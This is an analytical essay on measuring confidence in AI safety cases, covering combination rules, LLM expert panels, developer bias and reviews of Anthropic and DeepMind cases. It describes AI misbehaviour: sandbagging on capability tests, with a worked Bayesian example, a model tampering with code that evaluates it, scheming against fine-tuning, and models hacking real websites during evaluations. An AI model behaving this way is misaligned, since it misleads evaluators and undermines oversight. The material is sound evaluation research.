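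Bloomfield and Rushby penalize doubtful independence too heavily in one respect. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse and independent enough, so they multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. Multiplying makes sense if the conclusion would have no support should the methods turn out not to be independent enough. But if the only worry is that the methods overlap, the assessors could still rely on the 95% from testing, and the overall figure would be about 99%.

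### Multi-legged arguments

Engineers call an argument multi-legged if it supports one claim by separate routes, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had two legs. A British defence standard suggested using a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. Engineers had been using such arguments for years when Bloomfield and Littlewood began studying them, but there was no formal theory of how much a second leg adds.

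In their main example, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81%. The gain from a second depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81.0% |

In the last row the assumptions always fail together, so the second leg is useless. The figures never exceed 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid legs are no better than one. If they optimistically assumed that two valid legs make the claim certain, and the legs' assumptions were independent, confidence would rise to 97.2%. But they doubt that assumptions are often independent. For example, an engineer who finds that the tests did not represent real use has learned that the team misunderstood the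 system, and should trust the team's specification less too.

Littlewood and Wright studied this kind of link with a Bayesian network, a model of how beliefs about connected facts should change with evidence. The claim is that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands. One piece of evidence is a set of tests in which the oracle that judges the results reports no failures. The other is verification, a mathematical check that the program matches its specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may be wrong too, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. They assume the worst case, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

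The table shows how much doubt remains in three of their examples. The examples also differ in other ways, such as how good the expert expects the program to be.

| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is right, and if it is wrong | After verification | After testing | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62%, 29% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 12.5%, 50% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Almost 0%, 96% | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |

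The top row shows the paper's encouraging result, in which a second leg cuts doubt by almost two-thirds. But in that example the oracle is less likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong, so each leg tends to be sound where the other fails. Few developers could claim that about their tests. In the middle row, mistakes tend to occur together, which is more familiar, and the second leg adds little to testing.

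In the bottom row, adding verification to successful testing lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, although verification alone would have raised it from 80% to 96.6%. The expert in this example is almost certain that the specification is right but thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the program is perfect. Any program would pass verification against a wrong specification, but an imperfect program would almost never pass against a correct one. Passing is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Because a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong test oracle in this example, passing verification also casts doubt on the 10,006 successful tests.

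Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would meet the problem. But the same effect can appear with less extreme numbers. For example, evaluators might be undecided about whether a model has a dangerous ability and think that a capable model would sandbag 5% of the time. They run a set of hard tests, which a model without the ability always fails, a capable model that tries fails 5% of the time, and a sandbagging model always fails. They then add an easy task, which these three kinds of model fail 30%, 20% and 100% of the time, respectively. The model they are testing fails both the hard tests and the easy task.

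| Possibility | Before testing | After the hard tests | After the easy task too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | 50% | 91% | 83% |
| Has it and tries | 47.5% | 4% | 3% |
| Has it and sandbags | 2.5% | 5% | 14% |

Failing the easy task alone would have raised confidence that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 56%. After the hard tests, the same failure lowers confidence, because the main rival explanation is now sandbagging, which makes failure on the easy task much more likely. Evaluators should be suspicious of a model that fails tasks it should be able to do even without the ability. A safety case that lists every such failure as support may be including evidence against its own claim.

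### Making evidence diverse

The legs of real arguments differ in various ways. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe pairs that combine proof with testing, evidence about how engineers built a system with evidence about the finished product, or an elaborate argument with a simple one that covers its worst weaknesses. In other cases, two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. Each kind of difference protects against some shared errors and leaves others in place. For tests of a model's abilities, the main possibilities are these:

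| What differs | Error it can expose | Error that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | A quirk of one task or scenario | Sandbagging on all of them |
| Prompts, tools and surrounding software | Poor elicitation in one set-up | Sandbagging in every set-up |
| The testing software | A bug or tampering in one system | Poor choice of tasks |
| The team | One team's mistakes and habits | Faults in data that both teams use |
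| The method, such as examining internal states | Reliance on how the model chooses to behave | Misreading of what the internal states mean |

Testing software belongs in the table because an AI model may have helped to write it. DeepMind's reviewers warn that a model used inside the company could tamper with the code that evaluates it, which would affect every result produced with that code. They also note that many copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set during training) and so may fail in the same way. A developer therefore could not count one copy's check of another as independent.

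Having different teams run similar tests helps less than people tend to expect. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study by Henrion and Fischhoff of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world had checked one another's work, yet they were still overconfident about the accuracy of their figures. AI evaluators work in a much younger field and have little reason to expect that using several teams will protect them better from overconfidence.

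Evidence from a different method is most useful against sandbagging. The reviewers list the kinds of evidence that older industries combine, including formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons for design choices and checks on the development process. They criticise DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests. If s is 0.05, eleven tests with the properties assumed earlier have a combined ratio of 19.8, and a thousand more would raise it only to 20. Adding one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 to the eleven tests would raise the combined ratio from 19.8 to 59, if the new evidence had the same ratio whether or not a capable model was sandbagging.

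Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that legs designed to avoid each other's weaknesses would have to rest on more modest assumptions, so each would need more evidence to reach the same confidence. It is still uncertain whether gathering this extra evidence would make demanding targets achievable. Barrett and colleagues calculated that each part of a cyber-risk argument needed about 99.3% confidence, assuming that the claims were independent and all had to be true. They suggested that several diverse sub-arguments might improve matters. The gain would depend on how many causes of error those sub-arguments shared.

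## From ratings of assumptions to confidence in the whole case

Suppose a safety case needs ten assumptions to hold and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the assumptions are independent, the assessor should be about 60% confident that all ten hold. But they may not be independent, and the ratings alone are consistent with any figure from 50% to 95%.

### The range that the ratings allow

The case fails if any of its ten assumptions is false, and each has a 5% chance of being false. Adding these chances counts every way of failing at least once, so the chance of failure is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. The bottom of the range is therefore a confidence of 0.50, which is reached if no two assumptions can be false together.

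The top of the range is the lowest single rating, since ten things can't be more likely to hold together than the least likely of them is to hold alone. Confidence reaches 0.95 if the assumptions are either all true or all false. For n assumptions with ratings p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

- **Lower bound:** p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative
- **If independent:** p₁ × … × pₙ
- **Upper bound:** the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

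The two limits are called Fréchet bounds. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the conditions for the lower bound, but that bound holds whether or not the assumptions are independent.

Shared causes of error weaken the combined support that several pieces of evidence give to one claim, but they help when a case needs several assumptions to hold. If an assessor doubts ten assumptions because the same fact would falsify all of them, the case has one possible cause of failure instead of ten separate ones.

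| Assumptions | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Ten at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ten at 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

When the ratings are very high, an assessor can use the lower bound without arguing about whether the assumptions are independent, because it is close to the estimate that assumes independence. With twenty assumptions rated at 0.95, the lower bound is useless because it falls to zero.

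Averaging the ratings would hide a false assumption. If nine assumptions are rated 1 and a false one is rated 0, the average is 0.9, even though the case fails. Confidence that every assumption holds can't exceed the lowest rating, and an average can't fall below the lowest rating, so the average is always at least as high as that confidence should be.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's rules

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a case by adding doubts or multiplying ratings at every step. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from Rushby's institute, SRI, describes doubt about the top claim as the sum of the doubts about all the evidence, unless assessors adjust it. Confidence calculated this way falls as an argument grows and hardly reflects how the argument is organised. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use.

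Their new method asks what the smaller claims in each step are for. They think of doubt about a claim as a set of possible situations in which it would be false, each with its own probability. Every smaller claim rules out some of those situations, and the right calculation depends on how much the claims overlap:

- **Diversity:** the claims support the same conclusion by different means, such as testing and code analysis. The assessor multiplies the doubts.
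- **Partition:** the claims cover different circumstances, such as separate hazards. The assessor averages the ratings, weighting each by its share of the risk.
- **Containment:** one claim rules out only what another already rules out. The assessor takes the higher rating.
- **Cumulative:** each claim builds on the ones before it. The assessor multiplies the ratings, judging each on the supposition that the earlier claims are true.

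Bloomfield and Rushby apply the old and new calculations to three claims rated 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the cumulative rule, they suppose that the second claim has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and that the third has a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true.

| Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Adding the doubts | 0.55 |
| Multiplying the ratings | 0.61 |
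| Cumulative | 0.76 |
| Partition, equal weights | 0.85 |
| Containment | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 0.997 |

For the same three ratings, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. Choosing the wrong rule can therefore distort the result far more than misjudging a rating by a few points.

The assessor combines the confidence ratings of the smaller claims, then multiplies the result by confidence in the side claim and, if the inference is uncertain, by confidence in the inference. For example, ratings of 0.8 for the combined claims, 0.9 for the side claim and 0.95 for the inference give about 0.68.

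Load-bearing assumptions fall under the cumulative rule because the case needs all of them, so ten independent assumptions rated 0.95 each still give a confidence of 0.60 in the whole case. When the truth of one assumption makes the next more likely, as in the cumulative row of the table, the new method gives a higher figure than multiplying the ratings would. It also gives a higher figure when an argument supports one claim in several ways or divides a problem into separate circumstances.

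The partition rule needs care because it takes an average. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Their respective ratings are 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This average is the right figure if only one of these circumstances will arise and nobody knows which. But a system in use for years will probably meet all three. If 80% is the chance that it can cope with the rarest circumstances at all, confidence that it can cope with everything is at most 80%.

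Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to turn confidence in an argument into an estimate of risk. The assessor estimates the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, then weights them by the probability that the argument is right or wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. The overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the 1 in 10,000 figure would reduce the overall risk by only 8%, while halving the doubt about the argument, from 5% to 2.5%, would reduce it by 42%.

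### A panel of language models

None of these rules supplies the ratings. Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain some with the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The team lacked both the time and the contacts to recruit people, so it used copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The researchers created 50 artificial experts and gave each of them one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each expert estimated a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the experts received a summary and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

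The team tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme answers. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

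The researchers then took eight defeaters from a published template for arguing that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, and asked how likely each was to prove correct. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
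| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning (further training) | 19% | 5 points |

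The estimates are fairly repeatable but may not be accurate. All 50 experts were the same model, so they probably shared many of its errors, and the weighting rewarded experts for being consistent whether or not they were right. Seven of the eight means lie within 11 points of one another, although the defeaters concern quite different things. The panel may have judged each defeater carefully, or it may give about two-thirds to any objection that sounds plausible. The team could have checked by including some objections already known to be false. The Metaculus test can't show which explanation is right, because it used events with a definite outcome by a known date, and most of these defeaters have neither.

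Barrett and colleagues used made-up ratings, not the panel's figures, to calculate confidence in one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Multiplying the ratings gave a confidence of 0.17, and adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later found that multiplication was the right rule for this example, because each stage depends on the previous one. Their new method gave 0.22, which was higher than 0.17 only because they left out a side claim rated 0.8.

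The low total was still useful for comparing defeaters. Refuting the objection that attacks often go undetected for weeks would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, compared with only 0.20 for refuting the objection that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure.

Barrett and colleagues still found quantification hard, mainly because many of the claims are forecasts about people. No data show how likely executives are to take a profitable model offline when their own procedure requires it. Even a good panel would leave other problems:

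- Every added claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Assessors may correct for this by hand, but the correction is subjective.
- To accept a residual doubt about detecting new attacks, someone has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

Practitioners elsewhere are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. They conclude that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a trusted number.

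### Belief functions and Bayesian networks

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence points equally in both directions or that there is hardly any evidence. Belief functions, from Dempster-Shafer theory, distinguish these cases by dividing belief among "true", "false" and "undecided". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and leave 0.3 undecided. Belief that the light is on is then 0.2, but it could rise to 0.5 if all of the undecided 0.3 shifted to "on".

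For safety cases, Guiochet and colleagues assume that none of the basic claims or evidence is false, so each rating is split only between confidence and uncertainty. If either of two claims would be enough to support a conclusion, ratings of 0.75 and 0.50 combine to give 0.875, which is 1 minus the product of the doubts (0.25 × 0.50). The assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it prevents assessors from recording evidence against a claim. For example, they could not enter the CrowdStrike outage as evidence against DeepMind's claim about oversight.

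Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief functions plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps that build on it. They add that researchers have proposed many rules for combining belief functions and have not settled on one.

Bayesian networks handle dependence better. The assessor draws an arrow from each fact to the facts it affects, then fills in a table of probabilities for each fact. The tables can become very large. A claim that depends directly on ten yes-or-no facts needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, unless the assessor adopts a simplifying rule.

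Bloomfield and Rushby give a small example in which a wrong specification makes both a program and its test oracle more likely to be wrong. In their network, the oracle is the weak point. If engineers run tests only when they are confident that the specification is easy to test, the chance that a faulty program passes falls from about 14% to 8%, based on the published inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby report a fall from 33% to 13%, but those inputs can't produce 33%. A faulty program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, so the overall chance must lie between those figures.

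The advice about the oracle is still good, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the probabilities. They care more about how the facts are related than about the exact values. But this network has only five facts, and a similar error would be much harder to notice in the network for a whole AI safety case.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had seldom tested them by experiment or against historical cases, and had usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible.

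Of the twelve methods they examined, six used belief functions or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the counterexamples and explain why they think these don't apply to their own method.

Some counterexamples combine one weak claim with many strong ones. If nineteen claims are rated 0.99 and one is rated 0.10, the average is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own rules are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, but reply that the argument would already have failed the test of soundness, which comes before any calculation. That is a good answer for a claim rated 0.10, but less convincing for one rated 0.80 that has passed a lenient test. The average would then be 0.98, and an assessor would notice the weak claim only by looking at the individual ratings.

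Another counterexample shows that the average depends on how the argument is divided. Two claims rated 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the safety case's author splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each still rated 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and argue that each smaller part would deserve a lower rating. A simpler solution is to give the ten parts the same total weight as the original claim, which keeps the average at 72.5%. The author would still have to justify the weights.

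In the most damaging counterexample, under one method based on Bayesian networks, changing confidence that a list of hazards is complete has almost no effect on confidence that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side claim. They assume 90% confidence in the claims about the listed hazards and multiply it by the confidence in completeness.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, criticised method | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
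|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

Bloomfield and Rushby's figures are much more sensible, since an assessor who is almost sure that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident in the system. But a method can avoid known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies, and Bloomfield and Rushby answer with worked examples. In a version submitted in March 2026, they recommend their method only as "an additional tool". Researchers could test it by asking assessors to rate old safety cases without knowing what happened to the systems, then checking whether the systems with low ratings had failed more often.

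### Weighted scores for safety frameworks

Some published percentages look like confidence ratings but measure how well a company's safety policy meets a set of criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

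Anthropic's 34% is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%), not the probability that its policy will prevent a catastrophe. The score is for a policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Companies earn points for describing a practice clearly and committing to it, and lose points for phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company has defined the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score the presence of commitments, not their quality, so clear but far too lax thresholds could score highly. Similarly, a company could state an assumption clearly and be wrong about it.

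A weighted average is a reasonable way to rate policies because a policy that covers half of a checklist is better than one that covers none. It would be a bad way to decide whether a model is safe, since good governance can't compensate for a false assumption about what the model can do. Even for policies, the average hides serious gaps. All twelve companies, including the two with the highest totals, scored 10% or less on finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

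### Agreement between raters

Little is known about whether different people would rate an AI safety case the same way. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score three of the areas and another score governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the reviewers had seen the original scores, so their agreement doesn't show how they would have scored independently. In describing the process, the team gave no figure for how often they disagreed at the start. They did publish reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can check them.

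Other organisations rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considers matters outside the written policies, such as published safety research, so the difference is not a real disagreement between raters.

Safety cases have even less evidence of this kind. The ten runs of Barrett's panel show how consistent one language model is with itself. Neither METR nor the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case reported that a second team had rated the same claims without seeing the original ratings.

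Such a comparison would have to account for agreement by chance. In METR's reviews of Anthropic, the reasoning behind 22 of 36 claims was rated sufficient. Two raters who each gave that rating to 22 of the 36 claims at random would agree on about 52% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If two teams agreed on 80% of the claims, kappa would be only about 0.58.

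Small disagreements also grow when assessors combine their ratings. If one team rates each of ten independent assumptions at 0.93 and another rates each at 0.97, the first team's confidence in the whole case would be 0.48 and the second team's 0.74.

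## How conflicts of interest arise when developers assess their own cases

When raters make random mistakes, some ratings come out too high and others too low, so averaging removes much of the error. A developer's mistakes about its own safety case are more likely to lean towards the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Averaging the ratings of twenty employees doesn't remove a bias they all share.

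Developers may lean toward rating their own safety cases favorably for two reasons. The first is financial interest. The company earns money by releasing the model, and many of its employees own shares. A disaster would hurt the company too, but the revenue comes soon, while a catastrophe is unlikely and would fall mostly on other people. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to examine that evidence less critically. This can affect even people who act in good faith and have no financial stake. For example, an engineer who has worked on a model for a year without seeing it do anything alarming may stop expecting it to.

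Financial interest and confirmation bias need different remedies. A reviewer with no financial stake in the company may still absorb the developer's assumptions by reading its argument first. Confirmation bias can also lead people to overestimate risk, as when a researcher convinced that models are prone to scheming mistakes a careless error for sabotage.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified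 the danger and prevented the accident.

The people who worked on the case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The duct was among these hazards, and the ministry's team later rated it a tolerable risk. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported BAE's work without properly checking it.

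Thirty years of flying was good evidence against faults that cause frequent accidents, but much weaker evidence against a rare fire. To people who already believed the aircraft was safe, an unclassified hazard would have looked like unfinished paperwork. Confirmation bias doesn't explain everything, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that BAE had given its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, although BAE knew how many hazards were still open.

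### Wording the claim and setting the threshold

The table shows how each cause could affect five steps in writing a safety case.

| Step | Possible effect of financial interest | Possible effect of confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the claim | Narrowing it until the evidence fits | Omitting hazards that seem far-fetched |
| Setting the threshold | Moving it when a model is about to cross it | Assuming it must be wrong if a model that seems harmless crosses it |
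| Choosing and framing evidence | Publishing only the reassuring tests | Asking questions that presuppose a safe answer |
| Checking surprising answers | Challenging results that would delay a release | Challenging only results that contradict expectations |
| Accepting residual doubts | Accepting doubts that would be expensive to settle | Treating a familiar doubt as a minor one |

Someone who sees only the finished case usually can't tell which of the two was at work, and sometimes neither was. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally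 substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old threshold on a plain reading of it.

The change could still be an improvement. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that route to a weapon. He also concedes that a company that could never relax a rule would have to write lax rules from the start. But he objects that companies change their rules too easily, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. A developer could reduce some of this suspicion by assessing its next few models under both the old and new wording, so readers could see whether the change altered a verdict.

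A developer can also benefit from leaving a threshold undefined. DeepMind's researchers have written that society should decide which harms are severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* responds that until society agrees on a definition, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers. Otherwise, the company could dismiss any counterexample by saying the harm was not severe enough.

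### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows how bias could enter the choice and framing of evidence. The survey was the company's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months, assuming only modest improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

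Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and then reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

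METR considered the answer options a more lasting problem. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each put it at 49%. The survey therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low, even though Anthropic was using it to argue this. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The framing could have encouraged both kinds of bias. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety rules, applied to the model. Respondents therefore knew that an alarming answer could have consequences for their employer. The key question also appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents saw the expected answer before they replied.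 METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the framing might make some employees understate the model's abilities.

METR also worried about the follow-up conversations, because employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries.

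Selective follow-up can distort a result even without any pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think a model is likely to meet a threshold and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer:

| | Think it likely | Think it unlikely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Answer "likely" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Answer "unlikely" | 1 | 9 | 10 |

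If the company talks only to the six employees who answered "likely", three will correct themselves and the company will report the remaining three. The true number is four, because one employee who answered "unlikely" also misread the question and was never asked about it. Every conversation is honest, but checking only the alarming answers can only lower the count. The company could avoid this by checking everyone's answer, or a random sample of both kinds, ideally through an interviewer who doesn't know what each person said.

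METR's other main criticism was that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, but the developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. That result makes the survey less reliable, but if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overestimated Opus 4.6 and the survey was too cautious. METR's more specific worry, that staff may not know how much more a model they have barely used could do with better tools, suggests they underestimated it.

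METR rated the range of answers and the respondents' judgement as significant issues, and the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor ones. The significant issues would have weakened the survey even if a neutral organisation had run it, so the survey is not mainly a case of staff deferring to their employer's wishes.

Anthropic shared details of the follow-ups with METR, which expected Anthropic to make clear in the report that one person had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that respondents were to assume. These corrections would make the report's account of the survey more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

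Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its automated research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 despite deciding that the model did not cross the threshold. With a promise like this, a company gains less from finding that a model is below the threshold, because it has to write the report either way. But Anthropic still used the survey in its separate argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

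### Unchecked reassurance and accepted doubts

In the survey, Anthropic had surprising answers to check, but when a developer has no bad news, nothing prompts it to look again. In its August report, Anthropic argued in part that its automated monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. thezvi replies that the company had failed to notice its models' unintended internet access during evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI led it to review old records. This shows that the lack of known incidents was weak evidence that none had occurred until someone searched the records, though it doesn't show that the August argument is false, because monitoring of evaluations may differ from monitoring of everyday use. In a later letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to publish a complete timeline of the incidents and METR's findings in full.

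A similar problem arises when developers choose which hazards to assess. Anthropic's report considers eight pathways to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. thezvi argues that this would be strong evidence about other dangers only if the eight were like a held-out test set, which is a set of examples that a developer never uses while building a system. A company will probably handle the dangers it has thought hard about better than those it has not considered. An outside team could check for missing hazards by drawing up its own list first and then comparing it with the developer's, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend.

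Developers also decide which doubts are small enough to accept. DeepMind, for instance, left open the defeaters it had acknowledged and did not estimate their risks. Listing doubts this way earns a developer credit for candour but has no visible effect on the conclusion. The external reviewers suggest that an outsider should estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate, because the first figure people see tends to influence their own estimates.

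thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, that its August report concedes versions of his objections and then leaves the conclusions unchanged. That is not true of the main rating. Anthropic judged that its claims, taken together, implied a very low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, but it reported the risk as "low" because it had become less certain. The complaint is fairer about individual claims. For example, Anthropic admits that it may be wrong about its models' ability to act covertly, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were.

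DeepMind's products also create an unusual conflict of interest. Its safety case depends on Gemini lacking situational awareness and stealth, but the external reviewers note that awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, make a model more useful. For example, an assistant can help more if it understands which tools it has and what its users are trying to do. Improving the product therefore involves working to create abilities that would make the company's own safety case false, even if its engineers are careful about safety. The reviewers want the case to state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Otherwise, a team that has just spent months making its model more aware would have to decide whether the improvement mattered to the safety case.

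### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people examining a system's safety should try to show that it is unsafe. Almost any system has something in its favour, so people who set out to show that it is safe will find support and may stop there, missing evidence that they would be more likely to notice if they looked for ways it could fail. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case were influenced by Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* and began by trying to show that Gemini was not safe to deploy.

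They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind's case does not justify deployment. In the first, they criticise the use of test results. In the second, they criticise the reliance on human oversight, since people who supervise AI may trust it too readily, work under time pressure or stop responding to frequent alerts. In the third, they object that DeepMind assessed only the product, whereas aviation, nuclear and medical engineers also require evidence about the development process and the organisation responsible for the product.

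A reviewer's failure to find a flaw in a safety case is stronger evidence that the case is sound if the reviewer is hostile. Suppose a sympathetic reviewer would find a fatal flaw, if there were one, 20% of the time and a hostile reviewer would find it 70% of the time, and neither would report a flaw that wasn't there. The likelihood ratio in favour of a sound case is then 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, if the sympathetic reviewer finds nothing, and 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, if the hostile reviewer finds nothing.

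But real reviewers raise false alarms, and a reviewer who wants to find faults has a confirmation bias too. The DeepMind reviewers, for example, counted Knight Capital's losses as severe harm even though the losses didn't meet their own definition. Leveson's approach is a good way to find objections, but someone still has to judge how serious each one is.

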